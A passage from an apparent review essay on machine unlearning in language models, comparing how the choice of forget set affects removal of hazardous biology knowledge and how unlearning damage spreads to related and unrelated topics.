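A model that refuses to explain something may still know it. Developers who worry about this try to remove the knowledge itself, and must decide how much to remove. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish domain-level forgetting, which removes what a model knows about a whole topic, such as Harry Potter or biosecurity, from instance-level forgetting, which removes a single statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old." In both cases, the edit should also cover paraphrases, because a model that has forgotten one sentence may still answer a reworded question.

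The developer turns the request into a collection of texts for the model to unlearn, called the forget set. Xu and colleagues had the model write its own forget set, expecting it to match the model's knowledge better than texts from elsewhere. They compared this set with four other collections about biosecurity. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge and on a general test, after unlearning with a method called RMU. Guessing would give about 25 percent.

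| Forget set | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71% | 64% |
| Official collection | 28% | 59% |
| Textbook-style texts | 33% | 45% |
| Texts based on keywords | 70% | 62% |
| Texts selected by filtering | 56% | 49% |
| Texts by the model itself | 27% | 63% |

All five collections are supposed to represent the same topic, yet one removed almost none of the hazardous knowledge and two removed nearly all of it. The filtered texts lowered the hazardous score by 15 points and the general score by almost as much. The name of an edited concept evidently says little about how broad the edit is. (With two other unlearning methods, the choice of texts also strongly affected the hazardous score, but general knowledge stayed between 57 and 62 percent.)

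For instance-level forgetting, the researchers used facts about invented authors and had the model rephrase each one. With the rephrased facts, one method improved from 0.08 to 0.92 on a score of how closely the edited model resembles one that never learned the facts. Four others gained between 0.02 and 0.13. More varied examples helped the edit reach its intended targets, as one would expect if examples determine how broadly an edit applies, but how much they helped depended on the method.

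No method tested for making a model forget Harry Potter scored above 21 on the material the model should have kept, compared with 74.5 for a model retrained without the books. The instance-level edits damaged the models much less, but the two tests used different models, texts and scoring, so the gap doesn't show that broader edits do more damage.

The two sizes aren't category levels in any case, because a statement about Ron's age isn't a kind of Harry Potter in the way that a beagle is a kind of dog. To vary the category level, researchers would have to remove, for example, knowledge of all pathogens, then of viruses, then of one family of viruses, and compare how each edit affected the rest of the model's knowledge.

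### Damage at three distances

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, kept the size of the forget set fixed and measured how far the damage spread. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics by the similarity of their text and made 100 forget sets, each with 50 passages from one topic. After each edit, they tested the model on the forgotten passages, on other passages from the same topic, and on passages from the other nine topics.

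Their main measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For one combination of model and method, they also asked multiple-choice questions about the passages. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after gradient ascent:

| Passages | Perplexity, relative to before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.0 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.5 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
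| Other topics | 2.3 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The damage decreased with distance but extended beyond the topic. Average perplexity followed the same order for both models and all three unlearning methods, though two of the methods did far less damage at every distance and also made the models forget far less. But accuracy on the questions fell almost as much outside the topic (2.9 points) as within it (3.6 points).

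The topics in this study are clusters of similar passages, so two passages on the same topic are similar almost by definition. Even a sharp boundary therefore wouldn't have been evidence for an effect of category.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before making an edit, using 80 measurements of the texts. The best single predictor was the distance between the center of the forget set and the center of the tested passages. Predictions from this distance and two related measures of the centers had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the actual damage in Llama, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for predictions from all 80 measurements. The paper also reports correlations of up to 0.93 for the full set, which are hard to reconcile with these figures. The link between distance and damage fits the smooth spread that the inner-product account predicts, although the distances come from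 a separate text model, not the one being edited.

The variety of the forget set may matter as well. Sets of very similar passages tended to do more damage elsewhere, relative to how well the model forgot them. If that holds up, using narrow examples doesn't guarantee that the edit will stay narrow. But many of the 80 measurements overlap, so it is hard to isolate the contribution of any one of them. The passages were also ordinary encyclopedia text rather than hazardous knowledge.

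None of these studies of refusal and unlearning identifies a basic level of harm. CatQA would allow at least a rough search for one, since it divides harm in general into 11 categories and those into 55 subcategories. Researchers would first have to decide where weapons and financial fraud belong in this hierarchy. With matched pairs for every subcategory, they could then measure how sharp the boundaries are at each level, as Iordan and colleagues did for brain responses to dogs and shoes.
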